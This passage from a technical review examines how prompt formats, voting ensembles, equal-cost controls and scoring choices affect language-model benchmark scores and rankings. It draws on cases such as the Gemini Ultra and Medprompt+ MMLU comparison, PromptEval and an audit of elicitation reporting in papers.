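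Arora and colleagues also compared their method, Ask Me Anything, with self-consistency, which takes a vote over several lines of reasoning from one prompt. Both methods combined five outputs from GPT-J-6B. Ask Me Anything scored 75.1% on RTE, against 47.3% for self-consistency. It also scored higher on BoolQ (67.2% against 63.1%) and on the first round of ANLI (37.8% against 33.4%).

These differences are little evidence of whether varying the format works better than repeating it. The average single chain from Ask Me Anything already did better than self-consistency on all three tasks. Written reasoning also helped models this small very little, and a score of 47.3% on RTE is below chance. A fairer test would compare a vote over five runs of one rewritten prompt with a vote over five different rewritten prompts.

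### Later trials with instruction-tuned models

Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, tested a majority vote over answers to reworded yes/no questions with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several Llama models. GPT-3.5 wrote three interpretations of each question, and each model answered all three. The table shows GPT-4's results. StrategyQA questions need several unstated steps of reasoning, and PubMedQA questions concern medical research.

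| Test | Original question | Average rewording | Best rewording | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 80.4% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 77.9% |
| StrategyQA | 74.9% | 66.3% | 70.6% | 69.7% |
| PubMedQA | 68.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% | 81.8% |

The vote beat the average rewording by 3 to 4 points on every test. But on BoolQ and StrategyQA, the rewordings scored lower than the original question, and the vote did not make up the difference. On PubMedQA, the rewordings already showed most of the gain over the original question before the vote. The prompt for the reworded questions also asked the model to add relevant facts before answering, which may explain part of that gain.

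Across the three GPT models and three tests, the vote scored 4.0 points higher than the average rewording and 1.4 points lower than the best one. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, majority voting usually beat the chosen chain. The rewordings here changed how the model interpreted the question as well as the format. Rosales and Miret judged a third of a random sample of BoolQ questions to be ambiguous, and the correct answer to such a question can depend on how it is interpreted.

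The Llama results look much better, but they show why the handling of missing answers matters. On StrategyQA, Llama 2 scored 9.1%, 6.6% and 8.1% with the three rewordings, yet the vote scored 53.8%. Scores this low on yes/no questions suggest that the program could not extract an answer from most responses. Even if each rewording had succeeded on different questions, a vote that only chose among their answers could have scored at most 23.8%. Some of the vote's correct answers must therefore have come from elsewhere, such as a default label for questions with no readable answer.

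A single clear prompt can score so well that a vote could add little. In Krazius and colleagues' trial, GPT-4o-mini scored 90% on BoolQ with one prompt that restricted the form of the answer, and mistakes in the labels leave little room for a higher score. The result also shows that restricting answers, which caused so much trouble for GPT-J, does not generally handicap instruction-tuned models.

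*RE-PRESENT* (2026) changes only how the answer options appear. It starts from an ensemble of several models and asks some questions again with the options in another order. With models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, random orders raised accuracy by 0.40 to 1.05 points. Errors under the two presentations had a correlation of 0.34, so by the formula for effective votes, two answers are worth about 1.5 independent ones. Because the ensemble already combined different models, the gain for one model alone could be larger or smaller.

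Any gain also depends on which questions the prompts get right. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) combined two prompts at a time by multiplying the probabilities of their outputs. This helped mainly on questions where both prompts did moderately well. It helped less where one prompt was much better than the other, as the calculations for formats of unequal accuracy would suggest.

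### Votes with prompts written by a search

Some newer systems have a model write the prompts. *Dipper* (2024) uses a model to generate a large pool of reasoning prompts, then selects a varied subset and combines the answers. *ELPO* improves prompts by showing a model the questions that earlier prompts got wrong, then takes a weighted vote over the answers from several of the best prompts. It scored 7.6 points higher than other prompt-improvement methods on a test of sarcasm in Arabic. That comparison covers the search for prompts as well as the vote, so it doesn't show how much voting contributed.

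*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* provides better evidence about reasoning models. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide whether proofs for olympiad-level problems were correct and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of correct proofs accepted and flawed proofs rejected, so a model that accepted every proof would score 50%.

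The prompt format mattered even for strong models. One prompt required a strict check of each step and made models reject many correct proofs. It lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort by 27.3 points. With most prompts, the smaller open models instead accepted too many flawed proofs, sometimes after filling a gap in the argument themselves.

The team first had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B find errors in 140 flawed proofs. Twelve prompts together found the right error in 137 of the proofs, while the best single prompt found it in 108. But the combined score is a form of any-format accuracy, and it doesn't count false alarms. Used alone, some of the prompts rejected up to 37.3% of the correct proofs.

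The team also searched for prompts and a voting rule that would do well on both correct and flawed proofs. They ran the search for 30 rounds on 200 labelled proofs and used another 400 to choose among the best results. The final ensemble makes 12 calls. Five repeat a general grading prompt, and the other seven use different prompts, such as one for checking whether the conditions of each theorem hold. The ensemble accepts a proof only if at least eight calls do, one more than a simple majority, which makes it harder for a flawed proof to pass.

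For each open model, Naik and colleagues compared this ensemble with the best of three standard prompts. The largest improvement was for Qwen3.5-35B on the ProofBench set, where balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs that received the same verdict in three repeated runs rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The search had used only GPT-OSS-120B, but the ensemble also improved the other three open models.

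Two further comparisons help explain the gain. One long prompt containing all the instructions worked about as well as the standard prompt, so the extra instructions alone were not enough. Running the best single prompt 12 times, with the voting threshold that turned out to work best, also did worse than the ensemble. Extra calls therefore can't explain the whole gain. Because the team did not report how each final prompt performed alone, it is unclear how much of the gain came from better prompts and how much from combining them.

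There is less evidence for reasoning models without this kind of tuning. Nitarach's trial on olympiad problems, described in the section on theory, found no clear gain from mixing prompts. Other recent research on voting repeats a single prompt. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* did this with three reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b, so it can't show whether changing the format would have produced right answers that repeated attempts missed.

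Knowing in advance which questions benefit from more votes would also help. For repeated samples, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* estimated that choosing the best number of votes for each question could raise accuracy by 14 to 17 points over a single answer, but this estimate used the correct labels and was lower under cross-validation. Rules that chose the number of votes based on agreement among the answers or the model's uncertainty changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points compared with always taking 64 votes. For the weaker of the two models tested, more agreement did not mean higher accuracy.

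## What this means for comparing models by benchmark score

A model's benchmark score depends on the prompt formats, the number of calls and the rule for combining answers. Any of these can help one model more than another, so the model with the higher score may not be better, though readers usually assume it is when a table gives one number per model. The right number to report depends on what the reader plans to do with the model.

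### A number for each purpose

Average-format accuracy suits a reader who expects many people to write their own prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues want developers to report it routinely when they release a model. Best-format accuracy suits a company that will build the model into one application, because the company can test many prompts and keep the best one. Ensemble accuracy suits someone who will send each question in several formats, but it is hard to interpret without the number of model calls per question.

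The choice of accuracy measure can decide which model scores higher, as it did for the invented models X and Y. On LMENTRY, a set of very simple language tasks, models built on Meta's LLaMA matched models built on Google's older T5 in best-format accuracy, but the LLaMA-based models tended to have lower average-format accuracy because they did extremely badly with many of the wordings.

Mizrahi and colleagues also proposed a combined score for products such as chatbots, which need both a high peak and steady results:

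combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

On the rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B, an open model, scored 0.74 with its best prompt wording and 0.17 on average. The difference is 0.57, so its combined score is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.32. A steadier model with a best score of 0.50 and an average of 0.45 would get 0.48.

Under this formula, finding a better prompt can lower a model's combined score. For a given average, the combined score is highest when the best score equals (1 + average)/2, which for Falcon is 0.585. If Falcon's best wording had scored only 0.585, its combined score would have been 0.34 instead of 0.32. Reporting the best and average scores side by side avoids this problem.

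### Shared formats or tuned formats

Giving every model the same formats keeps the wording constant and stops evaluators from choosing a prompt that helps the model they prefer. The objection is that no format is neutral, because formats that suit one model often don't suit another. Even identical text can create different conditions. A reasoning model will work through a problem even without being told to, while an ordinary model may answer immediately.

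Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured how much this matters. They ran six models on seven benchmarks from HELM, a public leaderboard, using HELM's standard zero-shot format and four alternatives. One alternative kept the instruction but changed the layout, and another also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The other two used automatic searches to choose solved examples for each model separately, and one of these also rewrote the instructions.

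On MedCalc-Bench, which requires calculations from patient notes, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 Mini scored 34.0% with the standard prompt format and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0%. When the prompt asked for reasoning, o3 Mini scored 34.2% and Claude scored 35.3%. So o3 Mini's 13-point lead depended entirely on a format that didn't ask Claude to reason.

One argument for tuning prompts separately for each model is that developers will tune theirs too, so tuned scores are closer to what they will get. But the score then also depends on how much effort and labelled data went into the tuning. ERNIE's lead over BERT, for example, depended mostly on which model's ensemble weights the evaluator used.

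Judging by Aali and colleagues' averages, a good shared format can capture most of the benefit. Across all models and benchmarks, accuracy averaged 60.5% with the standard format, 61.4% with the new layout, 66.2% with the request for reasoning and 66.3% with the tuned prompts. Tuning could also lower scores. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, one prompt search reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score from 64.7% to 56.5%. That search had only 35 training questions and 35 validation questions.

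If an evaluator tunes the prompts, the fairest method is to give every model the same search procedure, the same labelled questions and the same number of trials. Some models may still benefit more from that procedure than others, so readers need to know what it was.

### Choosing on the test questions

Picking the best format by its score on the test questions inflates that score, because the highest score is partly due to chance. Suppose 20 formats all have a true accuracy of 60%, and an evaluator tries each on the same 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of 4.9 points, so if the formats' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 69%.

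A model usually makes many of the same errors across different formats of a question, which reduces the inflation. If half of the variance comes from the questions' difficulty, the inflation falls from about 9 points to 6.5. With 1,000 questions, it would be about 2 points. The same bias arises when evaluators use the test questions to fit ensemble weights, set a voting threshold or choose a rule for reading answers.

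Evaluators can avoid selection bias by choosing prompts on one set of questions and reporting the score on another, as Mizrahi and colleagues recommend for best-format accuracy. Questions used to make any choice are no longer held out. Naik and colleagues, for example, searched for prompts on one set of proofs and selected the final ensemble on another, so an unbiased score requires proofs outside both sets.

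Aali and colleagues kept the test questions out of their searches, but some bias remains in their headline gain of about 6 points because they used whichever of the five methods scored highest on the test for each model. The effect is small here, since the average gain is still 5.7 points, instead of 6.1, when every model gets the same request for reasoning.

Microsoft researchers checked for this bias when they designed Medprompt, a method for prompting GPT-4 on medical questions. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), they held back 20% of each dataset while designing the method. GPT-4 averaged 90.6% on the questions they had used and 91.3% on the held-back questions, which gave no sign that they had fitted the method to particular questions.

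### Whether an ensemble's score belongs to the model

Every answer in a prompt ensemble comes from the same model, so a correct vote is some evidence of what that model can do. But an ensemble uses more computation than a single prompt, so a comparison is misleading if only one model uses an ensemble, as when GPT-J with voting beat GPT-3's published scores.

Repeating a single prompt and averaging the results can have a large effect on accuracy. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tested a model judge that scores four responses and picks a winner. One call per response gave 71.7% accuracy, and averaging eight calls with the same prompt gave 81.5%. A smaller version of the model reached 79.2% with eight calls. It would beat the larger model by 7.5 points if the larger model used only one call, but it trails by 2.3 points when both use eight.

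A fair test of a prompt ensemble compares it with one good prompt, using the same total number of answers for each. *Paraphrase and Solve* (2024) shows how to do this for reworded mathematics problems. It fixes the total at N answers and divides them equally among K wordings. With a total of 40, for example, 40 answers to one wording are compared with 10 answers to each of four wordings. Any difference then comes from the wordings and not from extra sampling.

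Tests against repeated sampling have had mixed results:

- *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* found that repeated sampling gained much more than ensembles of several prompts or of reordered examples. The model was LaMDA-137B, an older Google model. *Boosted Prompt Ensembles for Large Language Models* (2023) adds that choosing or ordering the examples at random had no noticeable effect beyond sampling from one prompt.
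- *RE-PRESENT* asked disputed questions again, either unchanged or with the answer options presented differently. For its ensemble of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one more unchanged call without random sampling added 0.37 points. Reversing the options added about 0.8, and showing only the top two added about 0.5. The first and repeated calls ran on different software, which may explain part of such small differences.
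- Naik and colleagues found that their 12-call ensemble beat 12 calls with the best single prompt. This is the clearest result in favour of varied prompts, but the team had tuned them on labelled proofs.
- In Nitarach's trial on olympiad problems, where every condition used eight attempts, mixing prompts made no clear difference.

Sampling several answers from the same prompt can produce much of the gain from a prompt ensemble, and sometimes a larger gain. The evidence for varying the prompts is strongest where researchers designed them to catch different errors.

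Two methods that make the same number of calls can still use different amounts of computation, because some prompts produce much longer answers. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared seven reasoning strategies while accounting for the computation each one used, and found that sampling several lines of reasoning and taking a vote was highly competitive with more elaborate methods. Reasoning models make call counts even harder to compare, because they do much of their extra computation within a single call. In *From Medprompt to o1*, OpenAI's o1-preview scored well above GPT-4 models that used Medprompt, even without any special prompting.

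Ensemble accuracy is best treated as the score of a system made up of a model, a set of formats, a voting rule and a budget. Researchers can still use it to compare models if each model gets the same budget and an equally careful choice of formats.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 in December 2023

*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its Gemini models, reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. It was the first model to pass the benchmark's estimate of human expert performance, 89.8%. GPT-4 scored 87.29% in the same report. But which model scored higher depended on how the evaluators prompted and sampled them.

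| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| One answer, no sampling | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Vote over 32 lines of reasoning, with a fallback | 90.04% | 87.29% |

The method in the last row samples 32 lines of reasoning. If enough of them reach the same answer, it uses that answer. Otherwise, it uses the answer the model gives directly, without reasoning. With a threshold of 60%, for example, at least 20 of the 32 answers would have to match. Google set the threshold for each model using separate validation questions.

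Most of Ultra's gain came from the fallback. A plain vote over 32 lines of reasoning raised its score only from 84.0% to 85.0%. Adding the fallback changes the method only on questions where agreement was weak, so Ultra's direct answers must have been right more often than the vote on those questions, enough to raise the overall score by 5 points.

Google used the same number of samples for both models and did not use the test questions to choose the threshold. The comparison was fair in these two important ways, but the method suited Ultra much better than GPT-4. Google also took its headline figure from this method and gave less prominence to the single-answer results, where GPT-4 led.

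The same table compared some models under unequal conditions. The headline score for Gemini Pro, a smaller model, was 79.13% with eight samples, while Google's older PaLM 2-L scored 78.4% with five solved examples. With five examples and no extra sampling, Gemini Pro scored 71.8%.

OpenAI's partner Microsoft replied on 12 December 2023 with *Steering at the Frontier*. *Steering at the Frontier* applied Medprompt to GPT-4 on MMLU. Medprompt selects solved examples that resemble the question, has the model reason step by step, and takes a vote over several calls with the answer options in different orders. The vote is a kind of prompt ensemble, though the prompts are not zero-shot.

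GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls and 89.56% with 20. Microsoft then added simpler prompts and combined their answers with Medprompt's, using a rule based partly on the model's confidence. This version, Medprompt+, used 31 calls and scored 90.10%, 0.06 points ahead of Ultra. That lead is about eight of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions. At this level of accuracy, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.25 points, so the lead is no evidence that either model was better. It does show that a few days of work on prompting could change a ranking.

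Medprompt raised GPT-4's score on medical questions by 8.5 points, of which the vote with shuffled options contributed 1.8. Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* reports a zero-shot score of 81.7%. Random solved examples raised this to 83.9%, written reasoning to 87.3%, better-matched examples to 88.4% and the vote to 90.2%.

Rankings on other benchmarks changed without any voting. On HumanEval, a programming test, Google's table listed 74.4% for Ultra and 67.0% for GPT-4, with the GPT-4 score taken from an earlier report. Microsoft measured 87.8% for GPT-4 with a zero-shot prompt. On MATH, a mathematics benchmark, Google measured 52.9% for GPT-4 with four solved examples, and Microsoft measured 68.42% with none. The two companies may have tested different versions of GPT-4, so prompting alone may not explain these gaps.

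### Estimating scores over 100 formats cheaply

Running a benchmark in 100 formats normally takes 100 times as much computation as running it in one. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method that reduces this computation by testing a model on only a few of the questions in each format and estimating the remaining results.

The method comes from item response theory, which educational researchers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. PromptEval treats the formats as if they were students. It gives format i a quality θᵢ and question j a difficulty βⱼ, and models the chance of a correct answer as

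P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

With a format of quality 0.5, the model has an 82% chance of correctly answering an easy question (difficulty −1) and an 18% chance of correctly answering a hard one (difficulty 2). With a weaker format of quality 0, the chances fall to 73% and 12%.

PromptEval works in four steps:

1. It selects pairs of formats and questions so that each format and each question appears about equally often.
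2. It runs the model on those pairs, grades the answers and finds the qualities and difficulties that best fit the results.
3. For each format, it combines the real results for the questions it asked with the predicted chances for all the others.
4. It sorts the 100 estimated scores to show how accuracy varies between formats.

If an evaluator can collect only 200 answers for 100 formats, or two per format, each format's raw score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. This makes the formats look far more different than they are. PromptEval adjusts for the difficulty of the questions each format happened to get. More elaborate versions also use features of the prompt's text, such as line breaks and colons, so that results from one format help estimate the scores of similar ones.

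On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues estimated the distribution of scores across 100 formats using one to four times as many model answers as a single-format run. Twice as many was enough for accurate estimates. The middle of the distribution took fewer answers to estimate than the scores of the best and worst formats.

The distribution of a model's scores across prompts gives more detail than an average. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what someone with no prompting experience might get.

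They also ran 15 open models on MMLU in all 100 formats. Averaged over the 57 subjects, scores varied fairly little between formats, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first in every format. Within a single subject, the gap between a model's best and worst formats was typically about 10 points. So a ranking based on an average over many subjects can be reliable even when the rankings within single subjects are not.

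PromptEval's formula assumes that a better format improves the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. Sadrieh's results suggest that this is often wrong, since about half of the variation in those experiments came from formats suiting particular questions. PromptEval can still estimate a format's overall score well, but its estimates don't show how accurate a vote across formats would be, because it leaves most combinations of format and question untested.

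### Elicitation and the models that papers test

Prompt format is one part of elicitation, which also includes reasoning settings, tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work in several steps). *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) summarizes the views of three organizations that test advanced models. Apollo Research warns that models that fail with a bare zero-shot prompt often succeed with better elicitation. METR found that changes in elicitation made more difference than changes in model version on some tasks for AI agents. The UK's AI Security Institute treats any single benchmark result as a snapshot and looks at trends across models and methods.

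A low score from a simple prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The best elicitation method also changes over time. Solved examples were central to Medprompt, but *From Medprompt to o1* found that they lowered o1-preview's performance.

Gringras and Salahshoor checked how well academic papers deal with these problems. From 112,303 search results from January 2022 to April 2026, they identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to compare the best model each paper tested with the strongest model available at the time of testing.

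The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. Most papers didn't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that models were tested 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, so the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction.

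Many papers also left out details that readers need to interpret a score. Of the papers whose full text the researchers could analyse, 71.9% described their prompting strategy. Of those that tested reasoning models, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on, and of those that tested models able to use tools, 5.6% stated whether the models had access to tools. In total, 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18%) reported every setting that applied. A language model extracted this information, and the researchers checked its output on a much smaller sample.

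Gringras and Salahshoor counted a paper as a "compound failure" if it tested a model well behind the best available, had a weakness in how it elicited the model's abilities or reported the settings, and drew a conclusion about AI in general without comparing the model with people. Among papers in fields where such a comparison would be appropriate, 8.9% met all three conditions. The second condition mixes poor testing with poor reporting, since a paper that doesn't mention reasoning may still have used it.

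The audit didn't rerun any of the tests, so it doesn't show how many conclusions would change with a better model or prompt. It found no sign that papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones.

### What a score report should state

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist that includes the exact model version, test date, prompting strategy, reasoning and sampling settings, and tool access. A report that compares prompt formats also needs to give the full text of each format, the rule for reading answers, and how the evaluator chose the formats and weights.

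The scoring rule can affect how models rank more than the wording of the prompt does. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) scored 31 models with several rules from educational testing. Under one of them, the model eliminates wrong options and gets partial credit for each, but gets no credit if it eliminates the right one. Four of the six alternative rules changed the ranking more than rewording the standard prompt did. Because these rules reward different skills, scores under different rules are not comparable, and the new rankings do not correct the old one.

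A report should also state how many answers the model gave to each question. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, split the variance of a benchmark score into two parts. For n questions with k answers each, an average accuracy of μ and a variance in difficulty between questions of σ²,

variance of the score = (μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n

The standard error of a benchmark score comes partly from randomness in the model's answers, which shrinks with more answers per question, and partly from the choice of questions, which shrinks only with more questions. On MuSR, a reasoning test with 756 questions, the open model Qwen 2.5 7B scored about 51% on average over 50 runs. The standard error is about 1.8 points with one answer per question and just under 1 point with 50.

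Zhang and colleagues ran one model on MuSR repeatedly with the same prompt, and its best and worst scores were 8.3 points apart. An evaluator who ran 50 formats once each could therefore see a similar spread even if the format made no difference. Repeating at least one format several times shows how much of the spread is due to randomness.

The following invented entry gives the main information for one model on a yes/no test.

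| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Exact version, tested on 3 November 2026 |
| Settings | Low reasoning effort, no tools, temperature 0.7 |
| Formats | 20 zero-shot formats, the same for every model, with the full text published |
| Reading and grading | Last "yes" or "no" in the output; 1.2% of outputs unreadable and marked wrong |
| Average-format accuracy | 84.0%, with 90% of formats between 80.5% and 86.0% |
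| Best-format accuracy | 85.1%, with the format chosen on 500 separate questions |
| Ensemble accuracy | 86.2%, by majority vote over five formats chosen on the same 500 questions |
| Equal-cost control | 85.8%, by majority vote over five runs of the best format |
| Cost | Five calls per question for each vote, with the average number of tokens |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors for each score and for the differences between them |

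In this example, the ensemble scores 1.1 points higher than a single run of the best format. Running that format five times produces 0.7 points of the gain, which leaves 0.4 points for the variety of formats. If the standard error of that 0.4-point difference were also 0.4 points, the test would be too small to show whether variety helped.
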